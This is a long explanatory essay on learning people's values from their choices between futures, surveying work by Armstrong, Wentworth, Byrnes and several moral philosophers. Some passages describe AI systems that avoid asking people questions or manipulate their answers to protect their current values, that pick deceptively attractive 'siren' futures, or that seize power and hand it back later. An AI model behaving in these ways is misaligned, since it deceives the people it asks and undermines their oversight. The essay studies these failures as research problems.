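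To see how selection works, suppose that ordinary futures score 50 for appearance on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that one future in a thousand contains a hidden atrocity. Suppose also that the futures with atrocities score 70 on average, with the same standard deviation, perhaps because forced labour builds beautiful cities. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, we get the following figures.

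| Score for appearance | Share of these futures that hide an atrocity | Futures searched, on average, to find one with this score |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.1% | 1 |
| Above 60 | 0.5% | 6 |
| Above 80 | 11% | 660 |
| Above 90 | 42% | 18,000 |
| Above 100 | 82% | 610,000 |

The pattern depends on the assumption that atrocities make a future look better. If they had no effect on how a future looks, then at every level of the table, one future in a thousand would hide an atrocity. If hiding them made a future look worse, they would be rarest among the best-looking futures. Some of Armstrong's readers objected along these lines that a future isn't more likely to be bad just because it looks wonderful. They are right that he also needs to assume that making a future look good conflicts with making it good. This is often true, as when a factory lowers its prices by dumping waste where its customers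 will never go.

Armstrong recommends searching less hard. People could choose at random among the futures that seem good enough, or consider only the futures that a few real decisions would lead to. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and he thinks these are unlikely to include a siren world. But if one future in a thousand hid an atrocity, as in the example, more than 33,000 of these futures would hide one. Choosing at random from everything above 60 would still be fairly safe, but the person would lose most of their chance of getting one of the very best futures.

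If Ruth knows that a machine chose these futures for their looks, she could also allow for that and put the chance of a massacre above 2%. Lang and colleagues show that if a person knew exactly how a system behaved and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average. They call this case unrealistic. Even then, being right on average wouldn't tell Ruth which of the futures has the graves.

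### When the questioner has a stake in the answer

A questioner may also have reasons to prefer one answer, as people suspected of Exxon when it paid for the survey about oil-soaked birds. A machine can acquire such reasons without anyone intending it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers a machine that learns its values by asking people. The machine's provisional values affect whether it asks, whom it asks and how.

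In his example, which he takes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, the machine gives a probability of 0.5 each to two hypotheses about what is good, cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask somebody first. Without asking, it assigns the three deaths an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake only 0.5, so it chooses the deaths. Suppose it can predict that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, with a value of 1. Since 1 is less than 1.5, it doesn't ask. If it could have made three cakes or caused one death, it would have asked.

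In a cruder version, the designers have the machine judge its later actions by its present values. It then avoids the question even when it can't predict the answer. If it asks, half the time it will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, and half the time it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, again less than 1.5.

A machine that predicts people well can also ask them questions and still steer them to the answer it favours. Armstrong lists ways of doing this, such as asking leading questions, using ambiguous words and catching people when they are tired. The machine could also exploit the trolley problem. People react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally quite similar. If the machine is going to generalise from simple examples, it can present whichever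 case supports the conclusion it favours. A person choosing between futures can be manipulated in all these ways, because the questioner writes both futures.

Armstrong proposes that a machine should not be able to predict which way its values will shift. Its present probability for each hypothesis should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, whatever it does. Under this rule, a machine that can predict with certainty that the answer will be "cake" should already value cake. Ruth's questioner had to meet a similar condition when learning from her answers.

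The rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine doesn't yet know whether cake or death is harder to make, but expects to hear that the harder one is good. Its average stays at 0.5, but it still has a reason not to ask, because afterwards it will have to make one of the harder thing instead of three of the easier one. So the rule has to hold given any fact the machine might learn. Armstrong doesn't know how to build a machine that satisfies this condition, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

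He offers a rougher design that compensates the machine whenever its values change, so that it neither gains nor loses. Such a machine has no motive to rig the answers or to look for accurate ones. It would also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

Readers of survey results can make a simpler check by asking whether the questioner could have predicted the answer regardless of what the respondent valued. To answer that, they need to know which wordings the questioner considered and rejected.

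### Valuing something that doesn't exist

Wentworth also asks what to do about someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing it. Because there are no ghosts, we have nothing to compare the estimate with, whereas in the case of the hidden genocide we can at least say what the estimate got wrong.

People's values generally concern things in their own picture of the world, and a more accurate picture may contain nothing that corresponds to those things. A helper who adopts the person's picture will make bad predictions, but one who uses a better picture may not be able to tell what the person's values refer to. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of finding which real things, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's picture.

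Valuing something that doesn't exist often has no effect on a choice between futures. Suppose a man's utility is the happiness of the living plus the happiness of ghosts. If no possible future contains ghosts, the second term is the same in all of them and cancels out when we compare any two.

Problems arise when other values depend on the missing object. Abram Demski, writing about Wentworth's problem, imagines people who are honest, work hard, and refrain from murdering their relatives because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might not trust their own reaction. They would want to think carefully before anyone treated it as evidence of what they had valued all along.

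Few people's values rest so heavily on a single belief. Someone who burns incense for dead ancestors usually has other reasons not to murder their living relatives. They may also burn the incense partly to fit in or because they like the smell. A questioner can test this by describing two futures without ghosts, one in which the family keeps up the custom and one in which it stops.

Cases are harder when the object exists but isn't quite what the person thought. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it represents as the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its model of the world with a quantum one, the new model may not refer to atoms, in which case the machine can no longer evaluate how good a situation is.

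De Blanc suggests translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to the states in the old one that behave most like it. His program searches for the matching that lets each model best predict the other's observations and the results of actions. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five. The program matches the two ends to the old ends, the second position to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and splits the middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1, and every other position gets 0.

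But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position. The same matching would give the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is right depends on why the agent wanted to stand in the old third position, and we can't find that out by comparing the corridors. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Ruth could run into the same difficulty. Suppose she values untouched wilderness, and historians then discover that people burned, planted and hunted in the northern forest for thousands of years. She might decide that she had cared about the trees and animals, or about the absence of industry, or she might lose interest in the forest. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong contrasts easy and hard cases of extending a concept. A car painted a slightly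 different colour is clearly still a car, but what to do after an extreme change in someone's picture of the world can be unclear. Ruth's earlier answers don't show what she would say now, because she believed that the wilderness in both questions was untouched. The questioner has to ask again, offering one future in which this forest survives and another in which a smaller forest with no human history survives instead.

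### Questions, explanations and principles

Wentworth argues that asking people to rank the machine's possible actions, instead of showing them pictures of the results, would work only if people could predict the results. They lack the processing power to do so, and their model of the world may be wrong or may not include the action. Premodern thinkers, for instance, might have been unable to make sense of genetic engineering, let alone rank it.

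A simpler repair is to let the respondent ask questions. Ruth can ask whether anyone is being massacred in future B, and a truthful answer will change her choice at once. This helps with everything she thinks to ask about, but not with siren worlds, which still seem good after the inspectors have looked at them and asked questions. If an AI system is offering the choice, it also has to translate what it represents about the future into terms Ruth understands, and Lang and colleagues call getting such information out of a system an unsolved problem.

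A second system could look for faults that Ruth hasn't thought of. This could protect her if every terrible future has a fault that someone could explain to her. Armstrong has suggested that every terrible future does, but nobody has proved it.

The questioner can also take the person's beliefs into account. The viewers approved of the robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, so a system that knew what they believed could learn that grasping is good. The same correction works for Ruth. Suppose the questioner measures the gap between B and C with lotteries, as with Clara, and finds that it is 98 points. Ruth thought a massacre was 2% likely in B and certain in C, a difference of 0.98. If she cares about the massacre itself, it must lower a future's value to her by 98/0.98 = 100 points, which is correct.

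Ruth could give the same answers if she cared only about seeing the graves. To rule this out, the questioner has to describe a massacre that no one will ever photograph or report, and ask whether she would accept it for a little more comfort. The method can handle massacres once the questioner has thought of them.

Lang and colleagues prove that some uncertainty about a person's values can remain even if the questioner knows exactly what the person believed and has unlimited answers. If two sets of values lead to estimates that differ only by a constant, they also lead to the same answers. If every future Ruth saw looked equally peaceful, the chance of a massacre would change all her estimates by the same amount. Her ranking would be the same whether she dreaded massacres or looked forward to them, so the questioner couldn't tell which was true.

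When no such uncertainty remains, a small mistake about the person's beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values. Lang and colleagues also tested the correction with a simulated person in four small settings. A system that allowed for the person's limited view found the best behaviour in three, while standard training found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck.

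Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe her beliefs in terms of features, such as comfort and massacres, and her utility as a weighted sum of them. They show that the uncertainty disappears if her beliefs about the examples she sees vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. This requires knowing her features, and they admit nobody has a list of them. They propose starting from a broader set of features, perhaps taken from inside a large AI model, that someone could translate into hers, but they haven't tested this.

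Showing her everything would not remove the need for such a model. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to judge whether it is correct.

Explaining a future's consequences can tell the respondent more than answering her questions, because she doesn't have to know what to ask. It also gives the explainer a great deal of influence over her answer. Demski thinks she needn't follow every step, since she can reasonably believe that someone else is a better judge of something than she is. For example, she might trust a brilliant psychiatrist over herself to say how depressed she is. He proposes that a helper use whichever picture of the world she would trust to track what she cares about. If something she values turns out not to exist, the helper should revise her values in the way she would endorse.

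Wentworth hopes to find out more directly what people's concepts refer to. Trees form a pattern that helps anyone predict the world, so he expects even an alien would recognise it. This is plausible for trees but less clear for depression, which some psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other rather than a single underlying condition.

The questioner can also ask about principles instead of particular futures. If Ruth says that she would never accept a massacre for the sake of comfort, her answer applies to every future, including those nobody has described. Because it concerns the massacre itself, it doesn't depend on what she noticed in a picture. But somebody still has to find out which futures contain massacres, and decide whether a famine that the government could have relieved counts as one. The principle also doesn't settle how much comfort Ruth would give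 up to reduce the risk of a massacre from 2% to 1%. To learn that, the questioner has to return to particular futures, where she may respond to one vivid image and ignore the numbers, as people did with the birds.

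## Which values does a question about future outcomes miss?

A complete and truthful description of a future can still leave out something the respondent cares about, because some of what people care about isn't in the future. Suppose Tom promised a dying friend that he would burn her diary unread. Tonight he can burn it unread, or he can read it first and then burn it. He is curious, and a sleeping pill will erase his memory of the evening either way. From tomorrow on, the two futures are identical, including the ashes in the grate and the state of Tom's brain.

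Tom keeps his word and burns the diary unread. A questioner who describes only how things will be from tomorrow on can't explain this choice, because both options have the same description. A utility function assigns each description one number, so u(A) − u(B) is 0, and the noisy-choice formula gives each option a probability of 1/2 whatever b is. If Tom keeps his word in nearly every case like this, choice noise can't explain the pattern, because noise would favour neither option.

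Tom's options lead to the same world-state tomorrow through different world-histories, since he reads the diary in only one of them. Starting the description tonight would help only a little. The description would then include Tom reading a diary, but he wouldn't mind reading one that he was free to read. He minds reading this one because of something he said last year at his friend's bedside. Tonight's world-state includes his memory of saying it, but he would no longer feel bound if he learned that he had dreamt the conversation.

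People also care how an outcome came about, as Yudkowsky did when he objected to a hidden puppet master, and whether the procedure was fair. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, so both outcomes have the same utility, say 1. Tossing a coin then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and she should be just as content to hand the treat to either child. But she would rather toss the coin. Equal chances may not be enough for her, either. If she gave the treat to whichever child walked in first, both might have the same chance, but she might still feel that she hadn't been fair.

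### Going to the football game

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences. Someone who cares only about future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing what the world will be like after each one ends, especially long after. Other preferences can also be about what happens along the way, as when a pizza customer enjoys making the waiter run.

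Byrnes thinks people have both kinds of preference, and his main evidence is how we think about ordinary plans. "Going to the football game" is a bundle of things to do now and later, together with expectations about what will happen during the game and after it. A fan who wants to go wants more than to be someone who has been, and would probably turn down a ticket stub and a false memory of the game. Byrnes adds that people with these mixed preferences have still invented things like rocket engines, so people can care about more than end results and still plan well. He relies on examples rather than experiments, but Tom's choice is hard to explain without something like this view.

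Byrnes draws the distinction because he wants to design AI systems that people can switch off. A system that wanted humans to end up in control could take power from them now and return it much later, which a system that wanted humans to *remain* in control could not do. In Byrnes's terms, someone can care about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 and still care only about future states, as long as the period when the plan is carried out plays no large part in the decision. One reader asked why that period should be treated differently from later ones. The reader argued that wanting humans to remain in control is also a preference about the future, because it means wanting them to be in control at every moment from now on.

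The values this question misses therefore depend on when the described future begins. If it begins at the moment of choice, the description can include the football game and the years in which humans stay in control, but not a promise made last year.

Another reader pointed out that whether a machine can be switched off depends on what *would* happen if somebody tried. If nobody ever presses the switch, a list of everything that happens may not show whether it would have worked. The reader suspected that liberty is hard to describe for the same reason. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he is delighted to see, and gladly stays without trying the door. Someone who values freedom might prefer an unlocked room, even though he would spend the same evening in either. To find out whether he does, a questioner has to describe what would have happened in each room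 if he had tried to leave.

### Building the promise into the outcome

The usual reply is that the questioner described the outcomes too narrowly. Moral philosophers have worked on this because of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. If breaking a promise can be wrong even when nothing bad comes of it, consequentialism seems to be false. Philosophers "consequentialize" a rival moral theory by finding a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with that theory about which acts are right.

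In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard for an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act. Tom's options then have different outcomes, because he breaks his promise only if he reads the diary. Suppose reading the diary is worth 3 to him and a broken promise is worth −10. (These numbers, like the others in this section, are invented.) Burning the diary unread comes to 0 and reading it comes to −7, so he burns it unread.

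This handles Tom's case, but not the encyclopedia's example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. If every broken promise counts for −10, Abe should break his, since −10 is better than −20. That conflicts with common sense. Most consequentializers respond by letting the ranking depend on whose ranking it is. If Abe counts his own broken promise as −30 and other people's as −10 each, he will keep his word. A bystander who counts each of the three as −10 will hope Abe breaks his. Philosophers call values like Abe's agent-relative.

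S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions a stricter case, an absolute ban on lying. A consequentializer can restate the ban roughly as the claim that each person should give infinite disvalue to their own lies. But then two lies are no worse than one, and any action with the slightest chance of leading to a lie is just as bad, because a millionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Dreier suggested handling absolute bans by comparing options on the forbidden act first and considering everything else only to break ties. One lie is then better than two, but the tiniest extra risk of lying still outweighs everything else.

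Robert Nozick complained that moves like these are gimmicks. Douglas Portmore, one of their main defenders, starts from judgements about what a person ought to prefer and what they ought to do, and revises each in light of the other, rather than simply deriving the ranking from the verdicts he wants. He can also point to Abe's special responsibility for his own promises as a reason for Abe's ranking. W. D. Ross objected instead that if broken promises are bad, this is only because breaking them is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness.

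Dreier argues that a theory and its consequentialist version are the same view in different notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. A questioner who wants to know what Tom values doesn't have to settle what makes acts right. For her, counting the promise as part of the outcome is mostly a change in how the outcome is described, but it has a drawback.

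### A utility function for any behaviour

If the questioner can put anything into an outcome, she can explain any answer. This argument comes from Rohin Shah, an AI researcher. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises it: whatever someone does, they could have a utility function that ranks the history in which they do exactly that above every other history. In a related essay, AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has tricked a passenger into paying to go round in a circle, but the passenger isn't worried because she wanted the trip. The essay argues that with this much freedom in describing outcomes, any behaviour might be what a creature wants.

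Suppose Tom answers ten questions, each with two options. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and for each pattern there is a utility function over world-histories that ranks that pattern highest. A questioner who gives all these functions the same prior probability assigns each pattern a probability of 1/1,024, as she would if she thought Tom was tossing a coin for each answer. After nine answers she still can't predict the tenth, because half of the functions that fit the first nine predict one option and half predict the other.

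Suppose that before asking anything she had written down the narrower hypothesis that Tom keeps each promise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If he keeps all ten, the likelihood is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is more than 350 times as high as 1/1,024. If he breaks five, the likelihood is about 0.000006, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis. So the questioner can let world-histories matter and still learn something, as long as she names a few features in advance and applies them in the same way to every new case. She can't add exceptions afterward, for example by deciding that Tom doesn't value promises on Tuesdays because he broke one on a Tuesday.

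Moral philosophers have a similar worry that if every moral theory has a consequentialist version, "do whatever has the best outcome" may mean no more than "do what is right". Brown argues that it means more. He proves that a theory fits a single ranking of worlds only if it meets three conditions. The theory must permit the same choices to everyone who faces the same options. It must always permit at least one choice. And if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y must never be right while x is available.

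The last condition would also be a useful test of a person's choices. Erna, the dinner guest, would take the last apple only if there were also an orange. She could have taken nothing in both cases, so no single ranking of "apple", "orange" and "nothing" fits her choices. A ranking can fit them if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking an apple when there is other fruit. But if the options a person turned down are part of the outcome, the same outcome never appears in two sets of options, so nobody can fail the test.

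Brown sees a similar loophole in his condition about different people. If we consider only the worlds that someone could choose, two people may never face the same options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about arguments that inconsistent people will hurt themselves in a series of choices. These arguments require the same outcome to occur at several stages, which may be impossible if an outcome has to specify everything the person cares about, including the choices that led to it.

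John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Erna's manners can make two outcomes different, but eating an apple on a Tuesday rather than another day can't. The questioner must therefore decide what is reasonable to care about before she can find anyone inconsistent, much as she had to assume that b is greater than 0 before she could learn anything from Ruth.

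### Whose child, and which day?

A complete description of a world's history can still leave out which person in it is the respondent. Suppose a lifeboat can reach only one of two drowning children, Anna's daughter or Bea's son. Anna chooses the future in which her daughter lives, and Bea chooses the one in which her son does. They rank the two futures in opposite order, yet each woman wants her own child to be safe, and Dreier finds it plausible that each is right to. Brown compares this to a race in which both runners have the same goal, to win, though only one can.

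Philosophers represent such values by ranking "centred worlds", each of which is a world paired with one person in it. Brown shows that this ranking is never unique. Anna always chooses as Anna and Bea as Bea, so their choices can't settle whether Anna with her daughter safe ranks above or below Bea with her son safe. Brown concludes that there is no single good for everyone to maximise. A questioner can still find out what Anna values without this comparison, but can't use the two women's choices to work out how to add Anna's answers to Bea's.

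A questioner might try to avoid the problem by having people choose without knowing who they will be, as John Rawls did with his "veil of ignorance". An essay on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2003) uses the veil this way, and its author would rather be in a world where parents love their children and pay special attention to them than in one where everybody tries to maximise total happiness. This shows that he values parental love in general, but such a choice couldn't reveal what Anna feels for her daughter, because behind the veil she doesn't know which child is hers.

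Other values depend on when a person considers them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has gone for an operation that is safe but must be done without anaesthetic. Afterwards the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but can't remember which. He would much prefer to learn that he had the ten-hour operation, because his suffering would be over.

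If someone had asked him two days earlier, when both operations were still ahead, he would surely have chosen the single hour. On both days he is choosing between the same two world-histories, one with ten hours of pain and one with a single hour. His preference reverses only because time has passed, so a questioner who recorded his answers as a ranking of world-histories would think he had contradicted himself. The questioner has to record when he answered as well as who he is.

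Parfit found this bias much weaker when the pain was somebody else's. He imagines living in exile and hearing that his mother will suffer for months before she dies. Then he learns that the message was out of date, and that she has already suffered and died. He didn't think this would relieve him much. So a person's preferences about past pain may depend on when they are asked and whose pain it is.

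### Asking about acts and histories

The simplest remedy for Tom's case is to have him choose between whole world-histories, including the promise. If he prefers the one in which he burns the diary unread, the questioner can find out how much the promise matters to him by adding a benefit to the history in which he reads it. Suppose the diary contains his friend's recipe for plum cake, which he could cook from once and then forget. He may still burn the diary unread, but he probably wouldn't if it contained the address of a lost child.

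This doesn't show whether Tom minds breaking the promise himself or minds anyone betraying his friend. To find out, the questioner needs two acts with equal outcomes. Suppose the friend left a second notebook with Ines, who made the same promise. In one future, Tom reads his notebook and Ines burns hers unread. In the other, Ines reads hers and Tom burns his unread. Either way, someone breaks one promise to the same dead woman, so if Tom cares only about her privacy, he should be indifferent. If he would rather Ines broke her promise, he gives extra weight to what he does himself. The questioner can then add more notebooks and friends to estimate how much. If Tom would break his promise to stop five others from breaking theirs, but not to stop two, then breaking his own matters between two and five times as much to him as someone else breaking theirs.

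Tom could also be asked to choose between breaking one of his promises today and breaking two next year. If he wants to break as few promises as possible over his lifetime, he will break today's. Refusing would mean he gives special weight to what he does now, so what he values depends on when a promise is broken as well as who breaks it. But his answers to questions like these reflect on his character, so he may give the answer he thinks a man of his word should give.

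The questioner can also describe a decision that someone else makes and ask what the respondent hopes has happened. The encyclopedia describes a parent watching a man named Sergio, who can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. The parent's child is in the smaller group. Many people would judge that Sergio ought to save the larger group but that the parent ought to hope he saves the smaller one. A parent who had to make Sergio's choice might save either group, and the choice would reflect both what they want to happen and what they think a rescuer should do.

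Every choice between futures has this mixture in it, because choosing is itself an act. The mother who had to choose between her son's life and the forged letters could have the letters only by choosing his death. If she turned them down, she cared about something besides her own state of mind, but she may only have been unwilling to kill him. The questioner can instead tell her that the outcome is already settled, and that either her son is alive and she will believe he is dead, or he is dead and the letters will keep coming. If she still hopes that he is alive, knowing she will mourn him for the rest of her life, her reason can't be that she is unwilling to kill, because she no longer has a choice to make.

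## Should a felt pull or a considered judgement count as the answer?

The mother may dread decades of mourning and take comfort in the thought of cheerful letters, even though she knows they are forgeries. Yet when she thinks it over, she may be certain that she wants her son to live. Her attraction to the letters is a felt pull, while her conclusion is a considered judgement, meaning something a person endorses after reflection, whether or not it attracts them. When the two disagree, the questioner has to decide how to interpret each.

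### What feels "yummy"

John Wentworth, who came up with the example of the hidden genocide, trusts the felt pull. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he suggests we look for our values by imagining things and noticing which feel "yummy". He means that they fill us with longing, as if we would be more complete with them. In his view, the stronger the feeling, the more we value the thing. His examples include a mathematical theory of how minds work, a great night of dancing, and sitting alone on his balcony watching the city.

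Wentworth contrasts values with goodness. He learned from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films that being good meant not stealing, sharing with other children, following rules and not picking his nose. Some of these rules help people trust each other, but he suspects others exist mainly to make children easier to manage. In his view, our shared idea of goodness consists of whatever messages people spread about what other people should value. It overlaps with what people do value, especially where love is concerned, but the two often conflict. People have little control over what attracts them, so telling them not to want something usually leaves the desire in place and adds shame. His main example is gay men in societies that condemn attraction between men.

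A questioner who agreed with Wentworth would have Ruth picture each future in detail and then ask what she felt. The questioner would not ask which future was better, because she might repeat what other people have taught her. Ruth would also have to picture each future as already achieved. Wentworth's first reaction to the mathematical theory he wants is a mild "ugh", because he has tried to produce it and failed. He feels the longing only when he sets those failures aside and imagines the finished theory.

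Wentworth uses these feelings to identify ends, but he doesn't recommend acting on all of them. He describes a man called Albert, who throws out everything he learned about goodness and does whatever appeals to him at the time. Albert may end up broke, in prison, or without anyone who trusts him. His mistake is to ignore the consequences of what he does, so Wentworth's warning is about means.

### Crop tops and pillows

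Steven Byrnes replied that Wentworth had left out social norms that a person has internalised. Byrnes imagines a 12-year-old girl who is sure that crop tops with giant sweatpants look wonderful. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is sincere. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes, because she has not internalised that norm. She also likes to arrange her pillows in a particular way before she falls asleep, and has no idea how anybody else arranges theirs. Byrnes thinks that Wentworth contrasts desires like the one about the pillows with norms like the one about kindness, and that the girl's taste in clothes fits neither category.

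Wentworth answered that he didn't mean to deny this. If the clothes themselves attract her, they are part of her values, wherever the attraction came from. If she is drawn to the idea of being liked, then she values being liked, and the clothes are a means to it. A questioner could find out which by offering her a future in which the same teenagers admire her in a school uniform. If she would be just as happy with that future, she wanted the admiration rather than the clothes.

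Another reader argued that social feedback keeps training our feelings, so most of what attracts us comes from the same source as our ideas of goodness. Wentworth accepts that this happens, but he thinks we have to treat something as evidence of value, and he is very wary of using society's messages that way. His answer to Byrnes, however, weakens the case for preferring feelings to judgements. If the girl can pick up an attraction from other people and make it her own, she can presumably do the same with a judgement. Feelings do have the advantage that people can't easily produce them on demand. But this is more useful to Ruth in private than to her questioner, who can't observe her longing and has to rely on her report, which she can fake as easily as a judgement.

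### The sick friend

One of Wentworth's readers endorses helping sick friends, after thinking it over. But when this reader imagines buying a friend's groceries and leaving them on the doorstep, the errand doesn't appeal at all and mostly feels annoying. It would still be odd to say that helping friends isn't one of the reader's values. The reader adds that "What do you value?" is roughly a question about what someone finds desirable, while "What are your values?" is about their ethical principles. Someone who uses the two questions interchangeably may get different answers.

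Wentworth did not respond to this case directly, but elsewhere in the discussion he says that people sometimes have to work on things that matter as means and may not feel attractive in themselves. The trip to the shop is a means to feeding the friend, so he could tell the reader to picture the friend eating, just as he pictures his finished theory. This might produce the missing feeling. If it didn't, the reader might still be willing to give up an evening so that the friend could eat, even if nobody ever found out who had helped. It would then be hard to deny that the reader wants the friend to eat.

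Other readers gave examples of things they value highly but feel little about. One mentioned having a room to sleep in. Another said that a relationship feels more exciting when it is new but is worth far more ten years later. We seem to stop feeling drawn to things we have and expect to keep. A choice between futures can partly correct for this, because the thing can be missing from one of the futures. Ruth may feel nothing when she imagines sleeping in her own bed next winter, but a lot when she imagines sleeping in a doorway. Yet another reader pointed out that fear and disgust are also evidence of what people value.

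The most detailed objection to relying on the felt pull concerns abstract values, such as being logically consistent or caring about minds regardless of what they run on. We know at once that we would enjoy a party, but we may need a long chain of reasoning to see that a future violates an abstract value, and our gut reactions don't follow that reasoning. A future can therefore feel wonderful while going against something we care about, even when no facts are hidden from us, as the genocide is in Wentworth's example. The reader who raised this objection suggested the weaker claim that the feeling is evidence of how some parts of the brain value what a person imagines, to the extent that the person imagines everything relevant.

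The weaker claim suits the method, because the questioner can put a felt pull into Bayes' rule like any other answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people who value dancing have a 0.8 probability of feeling drawn to it when they imagine it, and people who don't value it have a 0.2 probability. Suppose that for logical consistency, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.10. If the questioner starts with a 0.5 probability that the person values each thing, a felt pull raises it to 0.8 for dancing and 0.6 for logical consistency. The absence of a pull lowers it to 0.2 for dancing and about 0.49 for logical consistency.

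| What the person imagines | If they feel drawn to it | If they feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Being logically consistent | 0.60 | 0.49 |

If a person feels nothing about dancing, they probably don't value it, but a lack of feeling about consistency is almost no evidence of whether they value it. Someone who used feelings as a direct measure of value would wrongly strike consistency off the list.

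One reader pointed out that a person's feelings about each future separately, like ratings of utopias, don't show what that person would give up. So the questioner should still ask the person to choose between the futures, even if they also ask how each one feels.

### The sadist and the addict

Another objection to Wentworth's proposal is that it implies some people should be cruel. A reader described a sadist who greatly enjoys torturing animals, although his parents and everyone else taught him that it was wrong. If pleasure reveals his values, he should obey the rule against torture only when that lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth largely accepted this. He noted that other people hate cruelty to animals, so anyone who wants to keep them as friends has a practical reason to refrain. But in a world where almost everyone enjoyed torturing animals, he said, people should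 torture lots of them, according to their own values. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they want their own values to be universally correct. In a related exchange, he said he would try to stop someone who wanted to hurt others, without claiming the person was mistaken about what they wanted.

This is a serious objection to anyone who wants to derive what people should do from what attracts them. It is less serious for a questioner who only wants to know what the sadist values, since some people may value terrible things. But the questioner needs to know what the sadist thinks of his own pleasure. If he delights in being cruel, cruelty is plausibly one of his terminal values. If his pleasure horrifies him, and would even if nobody else minded, it is much less clear that he values cruelty at all.

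Another reader made this point by comparing a heroin addict with a gay man, both living in societies that condemn what they want. Each feels a strong attraction and may hate himself for it, so Wentworth's account seems to treat them alike. The reader thinks the addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, but that the gay man is wrong about what he wants to want.

Wentworth had mentioned heroin in answer to a different question. He said that drugs can overwrite people's values, and that before this happens people usually want to avoid it. Once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo it. This may be true of a contented addict, but many addicts struggle for years to stop, and they seem to have their own reason to undo the change.

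The questioner can separate the two cases by taking away the disapproval. The addict could choose between a future in which heroin is free, legal and harmless and one in which his craving is gone. The gay man could choose between a future in which nobody minds whom he loves and one in which he is no longer attracted to men. If the addict would rather lose his craving and the gay man would rather keep his attraction, their answers differ even though their original feelings and disapproval were alike. The test isn't perfect, because a man who has absorbed other people's contempt may still feel ashamed in a world where nobody shares it.

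### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt made desires about desires central to the philosophy of action in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) cites as the classic source. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving, and wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. In Frankfurt's view, this makes the desire to abstain more truly his own, even if he takes the drug. A willing addict would try to restore his craving if it began to fade.

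Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but who doesn't want to act on the craving.

David Lewis defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Smith (1989), whose own subject is rightness, notes that Lewis was analysing value in general. Lewis's definition can therefore apply to Ruth's wilderness as well as to her moral principles.

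Like Wentworth, Lewis would have Ruth imagine the wilderness as fully as she can. He would then ask both whether she wants it and whether she wants to want it. The second question works well for the sick friend if the reader feels no desire to help but would like to feel one. It works badly for Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to desire the drug only as a means to understanding his patients and doesn't value being high. The questioner would have to check that a person wants the desire for its own sake, perhaps by offering the doctor a future in which he understands his patients without feeling the craving.

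In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. If an addict wants heroin and also wants to be rid of that want, we still need a reason to give the second desire priority over the first. Watson proposes instead that valuing something involves judging it to be good. People can want things they judge to have no value. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither thinks the act has any value, even value that other considerations outweigh. If they assigned values to all the possible outcomes, they would not give these outcomes even a small positive number.

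More commonly, people see some good in what they desire but want it more strongly than they value it. Watson thinks these cases differ in why people want something, so we can't tell them apart by looking at what they want. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, enjoy eating, or want to be well nourished.

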